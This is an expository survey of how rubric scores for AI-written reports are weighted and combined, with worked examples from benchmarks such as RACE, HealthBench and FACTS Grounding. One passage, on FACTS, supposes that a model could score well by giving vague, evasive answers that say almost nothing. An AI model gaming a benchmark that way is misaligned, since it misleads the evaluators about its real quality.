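One task asks whether social media has done society more good than harm. A report earns 5 points for covering at least five areas of society and 3 for discussing regulation, and loses 4 for sweeping claims without citations. A report that covers the areas, ignores regulation and makes a few sweeping claims loses half the penalty and scores (5 + 0 − 2) / 8, or 0.375. If the judge could only answer yes or no, and let the sweeping claims pass, the same report would score 0.625. Partial marks can move a score as much as a change of weights would. Partial marks also made the model judges less reliable. Their agreement with human experts was about 0.72 to 0.76 with yes-or-no marks and 0.53 to 0.57 with partial ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

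*DRACO* uses negative weights much more heavily. A criterion can add at most 20 points, while dangerous medical advice can subtract 500. Medical tasks have about 29 positive criteria on average, so even a report that met every one of them would lose at least 85 per cent of its score to that penalty. A weight that large hardly works as a trade-off, because no realistic amount of good work can offset the fault. In other fields, penalties are usually 10 to 25 points, which good work elsewhere in the report can offset.

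Nearly a third of the presentation criteria in *DRACO* are negative, compared with about 2 per cent of the accuracy criteria. A report can therefore lose points for bad presentation, rather than just fail to earn them. This seems sensible for factual writing, because readers notice when a report is confusing or biased in tone, but better prose helps them less past a certain level.

Expression can also sit outside the rubric altogether. Lei, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *DAComp*, tested AI agents that analyse business data, with a rubric that goes 66 per cent to accuracy, 20 per cent to insight and 14 per cent to completeness. A model judge assesses readability, charts and depth of analysis by comparing the report with five others. If G, S and B are the numbers of comparisons in which it does better, the same or worse, that part of the score is

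max(0, G − B) / (G + S + B),

and the final score is α × rubric score + (1 − α) × comparison score. A report that beats three of the five and loses to one gets 0.4 for the comparison. One that loses to more than it beats gets zero, and worse prose cannot reduce its score any further. The most that good prose can add is 1 − α, which gives the evaluator a clear limit to set. But depth of analysis is part of substance, so the comparison doesn't isolate expression.

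### Penalties for errors

Translation researchers can avoid choosing a weight for accuracy or fluency. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a rater marks each error in a translation and gives it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity, but doesn't assign a quality score. As *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) explains, a formula adds up the error penalties to give each segment of text a score from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst), then averages over the raters.

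*Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a large study of how people evaluate machine translation, uses these penalties.

| Error | Penalty |
|---|---:|
| Segment too garbled to mark individual errors | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |

Except in the first and last rows, an error's weight doesn't depend on its category, so a major grammar error counts as much as a major mistranslation. Accuracy counts for more only to the extent that accuracy errors are more often rated major, which depends on the instructions. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) defines a minor error as one where style, grammar or word choice could be better. It defines a major error as one that seriously changes the meaning, makes the text difficult to read or makes it less usable, so a sentence that nobody can follow is treated as being as bad as one that says the wrong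 thing.

Basing penalties on how each error affects the reader seems better than giving fluency a fixed weight. An awkward phrase and an incomprehensible paragraph are both failures of expression, but only the second is likely to mislead a manager about a contract. This method relies on raters noticing the errors, so a fluent mistranslation that nobody marks does not lower the score.

The evaluator still has to decide how many minor errors equal one major error. The 2021 study fixed the minor penalty at 1 point and tried major penalties from 1 to 10. The MQM standard recommends 10. Suppose Report A contains two major factual errors and Report B contains 14 awkward sentences, each a minor error. At 5 points per major error, A has the smaller penalty (10 against 14), but at 10 points, B does (14 against 20). The study also dropped the "critical" level above major, which many versions of MQM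 include, because its definition often depends on the context and raters would have struggled to apply it consistently.

More recently, Popov and colleagues had raters give each error a severity from 1 to 5. Debatable points of style get 1; errors that hurt readability, style or grammar without seriously distorting the meaning get 2 or 3; and errors that significantly distort the meaning get 4 or 5. If an evaluator simply added up these numbers, the penalty for a serious mistranslation would be 1.3 to 2.5 times the penalty for an ordinary fault of style, compared with five times under the 2021 penalties. A finer severity scale can therefore weaken the preference for accuracy, unless the evaluator converts the severities to penalties that rise more steeply.

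### Weights learned from ratings

An evaluator who has enough human ratings can estimate the weights by regression. Raters give each text an overall score and a score on each dimension, and the regression finds the weights that best reproduce the overall scores.

Suppose raters gave Report A 7.58 overall and Report B 6.58. Report A averages 5.67 for substance and 9.5 for expression, and Report B averages 7.67 and 5.5, so a weight of one half on expression reproduces both scores. The weight fitted by regression describes how these raters behaved. It would be 0.5 whether they decided that prose deserved half the weight or enjoyed the writing and didn't notice the wrong price.

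Jain (2025), in *Human-Aligned Long-Form Evaluation (HALF-Eval)*, applied this method to articles and blog posts. People, and later a model judge, answered a checklist about each text, covering matters such as originality, coherence and supporting evidence. The score was

score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ + error,

where each c is a checklist score and each w a weight learned from overall human ratings. For blog posts this simple formula predicted the ratings best. For articles a random forest did better, a method that averages many decision trees and so has no single rate of exchange between two items.

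The item that best predicted an article's quality was whether it had sufficient length, detail and evidence. The regression would give that item a large weight whether raters valued evidence or were merely impressed by length. When Jain then instructed the writing model to write long, complete and thoroughly supported articles, the average score on HALF-Eval's own scale rose by 16 per cent, from 7.56 to 8.78. That rise may reflect both better evidence and padding.

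The weights also depend on the training texts. Jain produced many of the bad examples by deliberately damaging text, for instance by misspelling 15 per cent of the characters, randomizing capital letters and shuffling paragraphs. Others were rewrites that contradicted themselves. A regression trained on such a collection gives weight to the faults that separated its good texts from its bad ones, but few real reports have randomly placed capitals. Jain also acknowledges that agreement between the annotators was extremely poor, so another group could easily have produced different weights.

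Regression is still useful for finding out what raters reward, but it is a poor way to decide what they should reward. For example, an evaluator who thinks accuracy counts most may find that fluency predicts the overall ratings better.

### Weights that a model sets for each task

The right weights depend on the question, because a beginner's guide needs clear prose more than a technical comparison does. RACE, the composite described at the start, therefore has the model judge choose new weights for each question. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RACE along with 100 research tasks written by specialists.

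For each task the judge proposes a weight for each of the four dimensions, and does so several times. With T trials, the weight for dimension d is the average

W_d = (w_d⁽¹⁾ + w_d⁽²⁾ + … + w_d⁽ᵀ⁾) / T.

The judge then writes criteria for each dimension, with weights that add up to 1 within the dimension, and scores the report and a reference report on every criterion. A report's score on a dimension, S_d, is the weighted average over that dimension's criteria. Its intermediate score is the sum of W_d × S_d over the four dimensions, and the final score is

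final = S(report) / (S(report) + S(reference)).

A final score of 0.5, which the paper prints as 50, means the report is as good as the reference. Du and colleagues added the reference because judges that scored reports without one tended to give them all high marks.

Averaging over trials matters when two reports are close. Suppose that for the supplier question, the judge gives expression 20, 30 and 40 per cent of the weight in three trials. The average is 30 per cent, just under the one third at which Reports A and B tie, so B wins by 7.02 to 6.82. Against a reference with a score of 8, those scores become 46.7 and 46.0. If the judge had run only the third trial, A would have won.

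Sharma and colleagues object that model-written rubrics and reference reports make this kind of evaluation circular. The objection has some force here because the reference reports came from Google's Gemini research agent, the judge was also a Gemini model, and the agent with the highest score, 48.88, was Gemini's. A model that gives higher scores to a certain kind of report may also set weights that favor that kind.

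Du and colleagues tested whether the weights helped. For each of 50 tasks in Chinese, three experts scored reports from four AI agents. The researchers then removed parts of RACE and measured how often it and the experts preferred the same report in a pair.

| Version of RACE | Agreement with experts |
|---|---:|
| Complete | 71.33% |
| No weights on criteria | 70.67% |
| No weights on dimensions | 70.89% |
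| No weights at all | 71.11% |
| Same criteria for every task | 68.33% |
| No reference report | 66.56% |
| Simple prompt for a score, without RACE | 58.89% |

The weights made almost no difference. The gap of 0.22 percentage points between the versions with and without them amounts to two of 900 comparisons (six pairs of reports for each of 50 tasks, judged by three experts). The version without weights did slightly better on another measure, the correlation between the agents' average scores from RACE and from the experts (99.69 against 99.54). Writing criteria to suit the task and including a reference report helped more, by 3 and nearly 5 points respectively. On this evidence, an evaluator with limited time should spend it on the judge's criteria rather than on fine-tuning the weights.

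There was also little room for improvement, because the experts agreed with each other on only 68.44 per cent of pairs. A better set of weights might not have improved the figures.

### When equal weights do as well

Wainer, in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976), proved that under very general conditions equal weights can replace regression weights with almost no loss of accuracy. He also showed that equal weights are more robust, which matters because regression weights partly reflect the noise in one sample. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), also found that equal weights are robust for prediction, and described how they could help the Denver police choose a bullet.

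The reason is easiest to see with two dimensions. Let substance and expression vary by the same amount across a set of reports, and let r be the correlation between them. One evaluator gives each half the weight, and another gives substance 80 per cent and expression 20. The correlation between their composite scores is

√[(1 + r) / (1.36 + 0.64r)].

| Correlation between substance and expression | Correlation between the two composites |
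|---:|---:|
| 0.8 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.86 |
| −0.5 | 0.69 |
| −0.8 | 0.49 |

Even if the two evaluators disagree strongly about how much prose should count, they will rank reports nearly the same way when the reports with better substance are also better written. Their rankings will differ much more if better substance tends to come with worse writing.

Comparisons between whole AI systems usually resemble the top row. In *DRACO*, seven systems ranked in the same order with or without the experts' weights. When Nagl and colleagues dropped the three dimensions of form from their law rubric, the order of all 12 models stayed the same on both sets of exam cases, partly because form hardly varied. On the smaller set, the published averages imply that every model earned between 7.5 and 8.5 of the 10 points for form, while scores on the rest of the rubric ran from 33 to 68 out of 100. Du and colleagues'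 four research agents ranked in the same order on comprehensiveness, insight and readability. On following instructions, only the top two swapped places, and they were less than a tenth of a point apart.

Their results also include two systems whose ranking does depend on the weights. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with web search and xAI's Grok Deeper Search, both from 2025, had almost the same overall score.

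| | Comprehensiveness | Insight | Instruction-following | Readability | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.99 | 37.66 | 45.77 | 41.46 | 40.67 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 37.97 | 35.37 | 46.30 | 44.05 | 40.24 |

Claude covered more and analysed it better, while Grok was easier to read. If one averages the published scores with equal weights on the first three dimensions, Claude leads as long as readability has less than about 26 per cent of the total weight. Weighting all four dimensions equally gives readability 25 per cent. Reports A and B are a more extreme example. A developer who ranks a dozen systems can probably use any reasonable weights, but one who picks the best of several good drafts has to choose the weights carefully, because they may face the conflict that Lim and colleagues found in translation.

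Wainer and Dawes also asked a narrower question than an evaluator does. They wanted to predict something that could be checked later, such as a student's grades, and equal weights are good at that. An evaluator has no later outcome that shows how much a point of fluency was worth. Equal weighting also depends on how the rubric is divided, since splitting fluency into grammar and style increases its share of the total.

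Du and colleagues use agreement with human preference as the missing outcome, as does any evaluator who tunes weights until the reports people like get the highest composite scores. But people's preferences may already contain the bias that the weights are meant to control. In the earlier example, a rater who wanted substance to count for 80 per cent still chose Report A because its fluent prose had raised the rater's opinion of its content. A developer with unbiased scores for both reports could match that choice only by giving expression more than a third of the weight. This would increase agreement, but the report with the wrong price would then get the higher composite score.

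RACE's 71 per cent therefore doesn't show whether its weights favour accurate reports, and neither does the small change from removing them. With or without the weights, RACE may make the same mistakes as the experts. To test this, an evaluator would need pairs of reports in which somebody has established which one is more accurate, preferably pairs in which the less accurate report is better written.

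## Combining the scores into one number

Suppose a third system writes Report C, which scores 1 for accuracy and 10 on the other four dimensions. It covers the whole question and is well reasoned and well written, but almost all its facts are wrong. With equal weights it scores 8.2, ahead of Report A's 7.2 and Report B's 6.8. The manager's weights, which put 0.4 on accuracy, lower C's score to 6.4, behind B's 7.5 but still ahead of A's 6.1.

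Changing the weights is a clumsy way to reject a report like C. If the dimensions within each group keep equal weights, C beats B whenever expression has more than about 13 per cent of the total weight, partly because C's perfect coverage and reasoning also make up for its low accuracy. Other ways of combining the scores can limit how much high scores offset low ones.

### Three means and a minimum

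The weighted sum is also called the weighted arithmetic mean. It and its main alternatives are:

arithmetic mean = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

geometric mean = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

harmonic mean = 1 / (w₁/x₁ + w₂/x₂ + … + wₙ/xₙ)

minimum = the lowest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ

The table applies them to the three reports with equal weights.

| Rule | Report A | Report B | Report C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Arithmetic mean | 7.20 | 6.80 | 8.20 |
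| Geometric mean | 6.85 | 6.67 | 6.31 |
| Harmonic mean | 6.49 | 6.55 | 3.57 |
| Minimum | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The geometric mean moves C from first place to last, but it still ranks A above the more accurate B. The harmonic mean narrowly puts B first. The minimum ignores the weights and every score except the lowest.

People who build indexes for comparing countries have the same problem. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) gives the example of one country with scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another with 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. Raising one of the first country's low scores from 1 to 2 increases its geometric mean by 19 per cent, while an extra point on any indicator increases the second country's by 4 per cent. The geometric mean therefore gives a country more reason to work on its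 weaknesses.

The geometric mean still lets a gain in one score offset a loss in the other, but the rate depends on the scores. With equal weights, a small gain in accuracy raises the composite x_f/x_a times as much as the same gain in fluency, where x_f and x_a are the report's fluency and accuracy scores. That ratio is 10 for Report C and 2.5 for Report A. For Report B it is 0.56, so improving B's prose would raise its composite more than improving its facts by the same small amount. The harmonic mean squares these ratios, so it favors improving the lower score even more strongly.

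These rules penalize poor writing as harshly as poor content. With equal weights, a report that scored 1 for fluency and 10 for everything else would get the same results as Report C. That might be fair if nobody could understand the report, but a manager could probably still get the right price from it. Report B's minimum of 5 also comes from its fluency score. An evaluator who wants to stop good prose from making up for false content, but not the reverse, needs a rule that treats accuracy differently.

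### Pass conditions

A pass condition does this by setting a minimum, t, for one dimension:

composite = weighted mean if accuracy is at least t; otherwise the report fails.

If t is 6, Reports A and C both fail and B wins with any weights. C would fail any accuracy condition above 1.

FACTS Grounding, a test from Google, uses a pass condition to catch answers that are accurate but useless. Models must answer requests about a document using only what it supports. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how three model judges first decide whether an answer addresses the request at all. They then check its claims against the document, and an answer with even one unsupported claim counts as inaccurate. Without the first stage, a model could score well by saying almost nothing. For example, if asked why revenue fell, it could reply, "The company faced challenges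 in Q3 that impacted its revenue."

An answer that fails the first stage counts as inaccurate and stays in the total. Suppose a model gives 20 evasive answers out of 100, and 60 of the other 80 are accurate. It scores 60 per cent. Excluding the evasive answers would raise its score to 75 per cent and let models score higher by evading the hardest requests.

The first stage lowered the nine models' scores by 0.4 to 2.9 points. It also reversed the top two, Gemini 1.5 Flash and an experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash, though the gap between them was within the margin of error. The effect was small partly because an answer fails only if all three judges reject it. This cautious rule seems wise, because the judges matched the reference labels only 67 to 70 per cent of the time on a separate set of 450 answers. The published error rates imply that two thirds of those answers had the same label, so a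 judge that always gave that label would have done about as well.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept this test with newer judges and added one on questions about images. To pass the new test, an answer must cover the essential facts and must not contradict the known facts or the image. Gemini 2.5 Pro met the first condition on 67.7 per cent of questions and the second on 58.8 per cent, but both on only 46.9 per cent. A simple average of the two rates would have given it a score of 63 per cent.

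This rule can be harsh. One description of a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it gave the wrong colour for the artist's signature. An answer that gave the wrong genus for a butterfly also failed, though there the genus was the whole question. A pass condition for a research report should probably depend on the facts that matter to the decision, such as the supplier's price, and leave minor mistakes to the accuracy score.

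Adding conditions also makes failure more likely. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports results on PhysicianBench, a medical test where a model has to pass every checkpoint in a case. If a report had a 95 per cent chance of passing each of ten independent conditions, it would pass all ten only about 60 per cent of the time.

### Deducting points

A third approach awards points for what a text does well and deducts points for its faults:

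composite = (points earned − penalties) / maximum points.

Suppose an evaluator awards each of the three reports up to 10 points each for coverage, reasoning, organisation and fluency, then checks ten facts and deducts p points for each wrong one. A earns 32 points and has six errors, B earns 25 and has one, and C earns 40 and has nine. If p is 1, C leads with 31 points, followed by A with 26 and B with 24. If p is 5, B leads with 20 points, followed by A with 2 and C with −5. B takes the lead once p exceeds 1.875. MQM also deducts points for translation errors, but it doesn't award positive points.

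Fluency can still make up for errors under this rule, since each extra point of it cancels 1/p of an error. But here the penalties have no natural limit, so a report with enough errors can lose all the points it earned.

OpenAI's HealthBench uses penalties to score answers in 5,000 conversations about health. Doctors wrote separate criteria for each conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and an answer meets a negative one by committing the fault it describes. The score is the total points for the criteria the answer meets, divided by the sum of the positive points. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out this formula, which is the same as in *ResearchRubrics* but without partial marks.

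Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, work through a case with four criteria. A clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia is still bleeding into a joint and has falling blood pressure. An answer earns 10 points for telling the clinician in the first sentence or two to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and 8 for giving a specific dose of the missing clotting factor. It loses 10 points if it fails to direct the clinician to emergency help. The graded answer mentioned fluids but gave no dose and did not say to call for help, so by the formula it scores (7 − 10)/25, or −0.12. Telling the clinician at the start to call for help would have earned 10 points and avoided the penalty, raising the score to 0.68.

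Evaluators disagree about how to handle negative scores. Ravichandran and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the medical assistant they tested, raise each negative score to zero. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* keeps negative scores for individual conversations and sets a minimum of zero only on the final average. If one conversation scores −0.12 and another 0.60, the first method gives an average of 0.30 and the second 0.24.

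Raising negative scores to zero hides the difference between a useless answer and a dangerous one. *NPCBench* (2026), which tests advice on a cancer of the upper throat, scores each answer out of 10, deducting 2 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one, with a minimum of zero. An otherwise perfect answer with five major errors scores zero, and a sixth error doesn't lower the score further. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a test of Saudi dialect and culture, keeps negative scores because a wrong answer with fabrications is "actively misleading, not merely unhelpful". That argument seems right for any text that people will act on. But a few disastrous answers can then lower a model's average so much that it barely reflects the quality of the rest.

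### Small errors in the scores

Raters and model judges make mistakes, and some combining rules magnify those mistakes. The table shows Report C's equally weighted composite for four accuracy scores near the bottom of the scale.

| Accuracy score | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Minimum |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 8.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 8.02 | 3.98 | 0.48 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 8.20 | 6.31 | 3.57 | 1 |
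| 2 | 8.40 | 7.25 | 5.56 | 2 |

*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a geometric mean to combine four signs of sound reasoning. In its example, the arithmetic mean stays at about 0.68 out of 1 even when one of the four falls to zero. The paper rejects the minimum because a single badly calibrated score could decide the result, and describes the geometric mean as smoother. It is smoother over most of the scale, but not near zero. If a judge gives Report C 0.1 for accuracy instead of 0, the minimum rises by 0.1 points and the geometric mean by almost 4.

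One precaution is to replace very low scores with a small positive number. *AdaRubric* (2026), a method for scoring AI agents, uses a floor of 0.00000001 in its geometric mean, mainly to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Its scores start at 1, so the size of the floor makes no difference. On a scale that includes zero, it would matter a great deal. If Report C had an accuracy score of 0, its composite would be 0.16 with that floor and 3.98 with a floor of 0.1.

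The starting point of the scale matters for the same reason. If 1 is the lowest possible score and an evaluator rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, Report C's accuracy becomes 0, and so does its geometric mean. This conversion doesn't change how the arithmetic mean ranks the reports.

The minimum has a different problem. It picks out whichever score has the worst downward error. Suppose a report deserves 8 on all five dimensions and the judge's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Its minimum score would average about 6.8, or about 6.5 with ten dimensions, so a more detailed rubric would make every report look worse.

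Unlike the geometric mean, a pass condition gives the same result whether Report C gets 0 or 2 for accuracy, because the report fails either way. Near the threshold, however, a tiny difference can change the result. With a threshold of 6, a report that deserves 6.5 would fail 31 per cent of the time if the judge's errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging four independent scores would reduce that to 16 per cent. Report B, with a true accuracy of 9, would almost never fail. An evaluator can therefore save money by repeating the accuracy check only for reports that score close to the threshold.

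Point deductions are steadier, because each mistaken verdict moves the total by one penalty, but a large penalty can still change the score a lot. In the haemophilia case, if a judge wrongly decided that the answer had directed the clinician to emergency help, removing the penalty alone would raise the score from −0.12 to 0.28.

### Multiplication in DR. BENCH

*DR. BENCH* (2025), a set of 214 report-writing tasks, multiplies three measures:

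score = 100 × Q × (1 − D) × T.

Q measures quality from 0 to 1, with half the weight on expert criteria for the task and half on a general rubric for reports. D measures drift from the topic, also from 0 to 1. Experts choose five keywords that a focused report should contain and five that suggest a digression. Missing keywords from the first group have 70 per cent of the weight in D. T is a bonus, from 1 to 1.2, for citing sources that the experts trust.

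The three factors do not affect the score equally. A report that drifted completely would score zero, but one that cited none of the trusted sources would lose at most a sixth of its possible score. In practice, the models' average bonuses ranged only from 1.003 to 1.038, so trustworthiness had little effect.

Topical focus had more influence on the ranking. Kimi-K2 had the highest quality score of the 13 systems, 0.671, but ranked fourth overall. It kept 47 per cent of that score after the penalty for drift, while the winner, Qwen's research agent, kept 52 per cent of its 0.635. The penalty is based on a keyword count, which is a rough basis for such a large deduction. In the benchmark's example, the word "women" is a sign of digression in a report on men's football, but a good report might include a useful comparison with the women's game.

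Multiplication also doesn't prevent compensation inside Q, which is an ordinary weighted sum. A report that met every general criterion but none of the task criteria would have a quality of 0.5, above the averages of five of the 13 systems. That is too high for a report that did nothing the task asked for. Good prose alone would not earn that score, though, because the general rubric covers analysis and citations as well as structure and formatting.

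### When the rule matters

If a report's scores are similar, the choice of mean hardly matters. A report with scores of 7, 7, 7, 8 and 8 has an arithmetic mean of 7.40 and a geometric mean of 7.38. The rules give noticeably different results for reports like C, and how often such reports occur depends on the systems being compared.

Two experiments from 2026 had different results. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed and changed only how it weighted and grouped them. None of the changes brought a consistent improvement. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) turned each rubric into a fixed network of rules, including some that prevent strength on one criterion from offsetting weakness on another. Its scores exactly matched the reference scores more often than those from weighted aggregation did on all four datasets where the judge scored texts one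 at a time.

The first experiment compared different ways of weighting, which could explain why it found so little. Changing the weights still lets high scores on some criteria make up for low scores on others, while a rule that prevents this can change the result completely. The second experiment's network also controls the order in which the judge's answers feed into one another, so the gains may not come from such rules alone. An evaluator who already has good criteria probably gains most from adding a pass condition for the few failures that no other score should offset.

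### Rankings without exact weights

An evaluator can sometimes rank reports without settling on exact weights. With equal weights within each group, Report B beats Report A whenever substance has more than two thirds of the total weight. A manager who is sure that substance should have more than two thirds doesn't need to choose between 70 and 80 per cent to rank these two reports. Knowing only that doesn't settle the comparison between B and Report C, although C beats B at both 70 and 80 per cent.

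Another option is to compare reports dimension by dimension. One report dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. B would dominate a report with the same scores except for an accuracy of 8, and would get a higher composite score with any positive weights. None of Reports A, B and C dominates another, so this method rules out none of them.

Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025) extend this idea from single texts to whole systems in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*. They consider every way of assigning values to texts that meets two conditions. A text that is at least as good as another on every measure must receive at least as high a value, and the sizes of differences count only on measures where those sizes are meaningful. In human ratings, for instance, the gap between 2 and 3 need not equal the gap between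 4 and 5. One system dominates another if its average value is at least as high under every permitted valuation. The systems that no other system strictly dominates form the GSD-front.

The researchers tested the method on 300 continuations of passages from Wikipedia and Wikinews. Each of 50 passages had its original human continuation and five from a language model, each produced with a different way of choosing the next word. Two of the researchers rated the texts from 1 to 5 without knowing where they came from, and an automatic measure provided a third score. A statistical test showed that human writing belonged in the front, meaning that none of the five methods outperformed it. Human writing was not necessarily better than all of them, because members of the front can be impossible to compare.

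The result was also fragile, remaining statistically significant only if no more than one of the 50 passages broke the test's assumptions about sampling. The method still involved combining scores, since the automatic measure, Q*Text, is a harmonic mean of coherence, diversity and predictability. Its formula determines how much a gain in one can offset a loss in another.

When one quality should never compensate for another, the OECD handbook recommends comparing each pair of countries and adding up the weights of the indicators on which each is better, ignoring the size of the differences. The weights then represent importance instead of rates of exchange. But with the manager's weights, Report C beats B by 0.6 to 0.4 and A by 0.5 to 0.4, with a tie on fluency. Report C comes first despite having almost no correct facts, because a large loss on accuracy counts the same as a narrow one. Blocking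 trade-offs in this way therefore doesn't enforce a minimum standard. Comparisons in pairs can also go in a circle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A.

### One number or a profile

The simplest alternative is to publish the separate scores as a profile. The OECD handbook describes a long dispute over whether to combine scores. Supporters of a single number believe it can capture something real and attracts attention from the media and policymakers. Opponents would stop at a well-chosen set of separate indicators, mainly because they consider the weights arbitrary. The handbook doesn't take a side, but it warns that a composite may "disguise serious failings in some dimensions".

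An average score can hide large differences between models. The FACTS leaderboard's overall score is the average of four tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.1 overall and GPT-5 scored 61.8, but GPT-5 was nearly 14 points better at answering questions with web search and worse on the other three tests. Cheng and colleagues write that analysing the tests separately gives the most complete insight, and that they publish the average to make comparison easier.

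For generated text, whether to combine the scores depends on who or what will use them. A program that picks the best of 20 drafts needs an ordering, and training a model usually requires a single reward. A manager with three reports can look at five scores for each and ask why one score is a 1. But even with a profile, the manager still has to weight the scores, may weight them differently next time, and could be impressed by Report C's four perfect scores.

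Publishing the separate scores alongside the total takes little effort, and they help most when the total penalizes serious flaws too lightly. *ReviewGrounder* (2026), which scores AI-written reviews of scientific papers, reports a total along with eight separate scores. Seven dimensions earn up to 2 points each, and the eighth deducts 2 points for severe false or contradictory claims. A review with such claims can still total 12 out of 14, and only the separate scores show why it lost 2 points.

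## Checking which dimension decides the ranking

A dimension with a small weight can still decide a ranking. If accuracy scores all fall between 7 and 8 while fluency scores run from 2 to 10, the ranking will mostly follow fluency, even if fluency has only 30 per cent of the weight. An evaluator can detect this from the scores alone, but has to change the texts and rescore them to find out whether fluent prose has also raised the accuracy scores.

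### Effective weights

The weight written in the formula is a dimension's nominal weight. Its effective weight is the share of the variation in composite scores that the dimension produces. Variance measures variation as the average squared distance from the mean, and covariance measures how far two sets of scores rise and fall together. The variance of the composite C is its covariance with itself. Because C is a weighted sum, that variance splits into one term for each dimension:

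Var(C) = w₁Cov(x₁, C) + w₂Cov(x₂, C) + … + wₙCov(xₙ, C).

Dividing each term by the total gives the effective weight of dimension i,

wᵢCov(xᵢ, C) / Var(C),

and the effective weights add up to 1. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, trace this measure to work by Stanley and Wang in 1968 on the statistics of testing.

If the dimensions are uncorrelated, Cov(xᵢ, C) equals wᵢVar(xᵢ), so each dimension's effective weight is proportional to the square of the product of its nominal weight and standard deviation. If a judge gives almost every report a similar score for substance but uses most of the scale for expression, expression can have the larger effective weight even when its nominal weight is smaller.

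| | Nominal weight | Standard deviation | Product | Product squared | Effective weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Substance | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.1225 | 25% |
| Expression | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.3600 | 75% |

Expression accounts for three quarters of the variance in the composite, though it carries less than a third of the weight. A typical difference in expression moves the composite by 0.6 points, compared with 0.35 for substance.

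One remedy is to standardize the scores by dividing each dimension's scores by their standard deviation before applying the weights. The products of weight and standard deviation are then 0.7 and 0.3, and their squares are 0.49 and 0.09. If the scores are uncorrelated, expression produces about 16 per cent of the variance, well below 30 per cent, because squaring increases the larger weight's share. Expression would need a nominal weight of about 0.4 to produce 30 per cent. A positive correlation between the standardized scores also raises expression's share, to 25 per cent at a correlation of 0.5 and exactly 30 per cent at a perfect correlation.

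For a pair of reports, a dimension's effective weight is its contribution to the lead divided by the lead. This can be negative, so it is awkward to call it a share. With equal nominal weights, Report A beats Report B by 0.4 points. Fluency adds 1 point to A's lead and organisation adds 0.6, while accuracy takes away 1 point and reasoning 0.2. Fluency therefore has an effective weight of 250 per cent and accuracy has minus 250. The total is still 100 per cent, but it makes more sense to read such figures as a warning that the winning report scored lower on accuracy.

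### When every text is fluent

The opposite can happen when all the reports come from good language models. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.2 for expression and 1.5 for substance. With the same nominal weights of 0.3 and 0.7, expression accounts for 0.3 per cent of the variance. Even if the evaluator raised its weight to one half, it would account for less than 2 per cent. The German law exams came close to this, since the models' scores for form hardly differed.

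Standardizing would be a mistake here. One point of expression on the original scale would count more than three times as much as one point of substance, and differences of 0.2 points may be little more than the judge's inconsistency. An evaluator should first find out why a dimension's scores are close together. If the reports are about equally accurate, the ranking should probably depend on the prose. If the judge gives every report 7 for accuracy because it cannot check the facts, standardizing will not help, and the evaluator needs a better accuracy check.

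Effective weights also describe only rankings. *A more generally useful measure of the weight of examination components* questions variance-based measures for exams that grade candidates against a fixed standard. The same problem arises if a report needs a composite of 7 to pass. If every report scores 9 for expression, each gets 2.7 points from it and needs 6.1 for substance to pass. If every report scores 5 for expression, each needs 7.9 for substance. Expression has an effective weight of zero in both cases because its scores don't vary, yet it changes which reports pass.

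Some of the variance is also noise. Brennan (2016), in *Nominal Weights in Multivariate Generalizability Theory*, uses an invented exam with nominal weights of 0.6 for its 100 multiple-choice questions and 0.4 for its four written ones. The written questions produce 42 per cent of the variance in candidates' underlying performance, close to the intended 40, but 68 per cent of the error variance. Similarly, in a composite for reports, a dimension that the judge scores inconsistently could have the right effective weight overall and still cause most of the random changes in rank.

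This matters most when the systems are close. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimates that several benchmarks with model judges cannot reliably detect differences smaller than 0.41 to 1.24 points on a 0-to-5 scale, depending on the benchmark. The median reported improvement was 0.28. When the comparison was limited to ten current frontier models, differences between systems accounted for 1.9 to 4.2 per cent of the variance on three of the four question sets. An evaluator who ranks systems should therefore calculate effective weights from each system's average scores, because in the scores for single reports, differences between questions and random errors could hide the differences between systems.

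### Stated and actual importance

Rankings of universities and countries have the same problem, and their publishers usually present the weights as the importance of each component. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who gives publications, teaching and administrative work equal weight. If the publication scores have seven times the variance of each of the other two, and the three are uncorrelated, publications account for 78 per cent of the variance in the total.

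Even if the dean standardizes the scores, they could still count unequally. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, the squared correlation with the total is 0.66 for each of them and 0.23 for publications. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts nearly three times as much as publications. In a rubric for reports, organisation and fluency might also be correlated and so count for more, particularly if both scores reflect one general impression of the prose.

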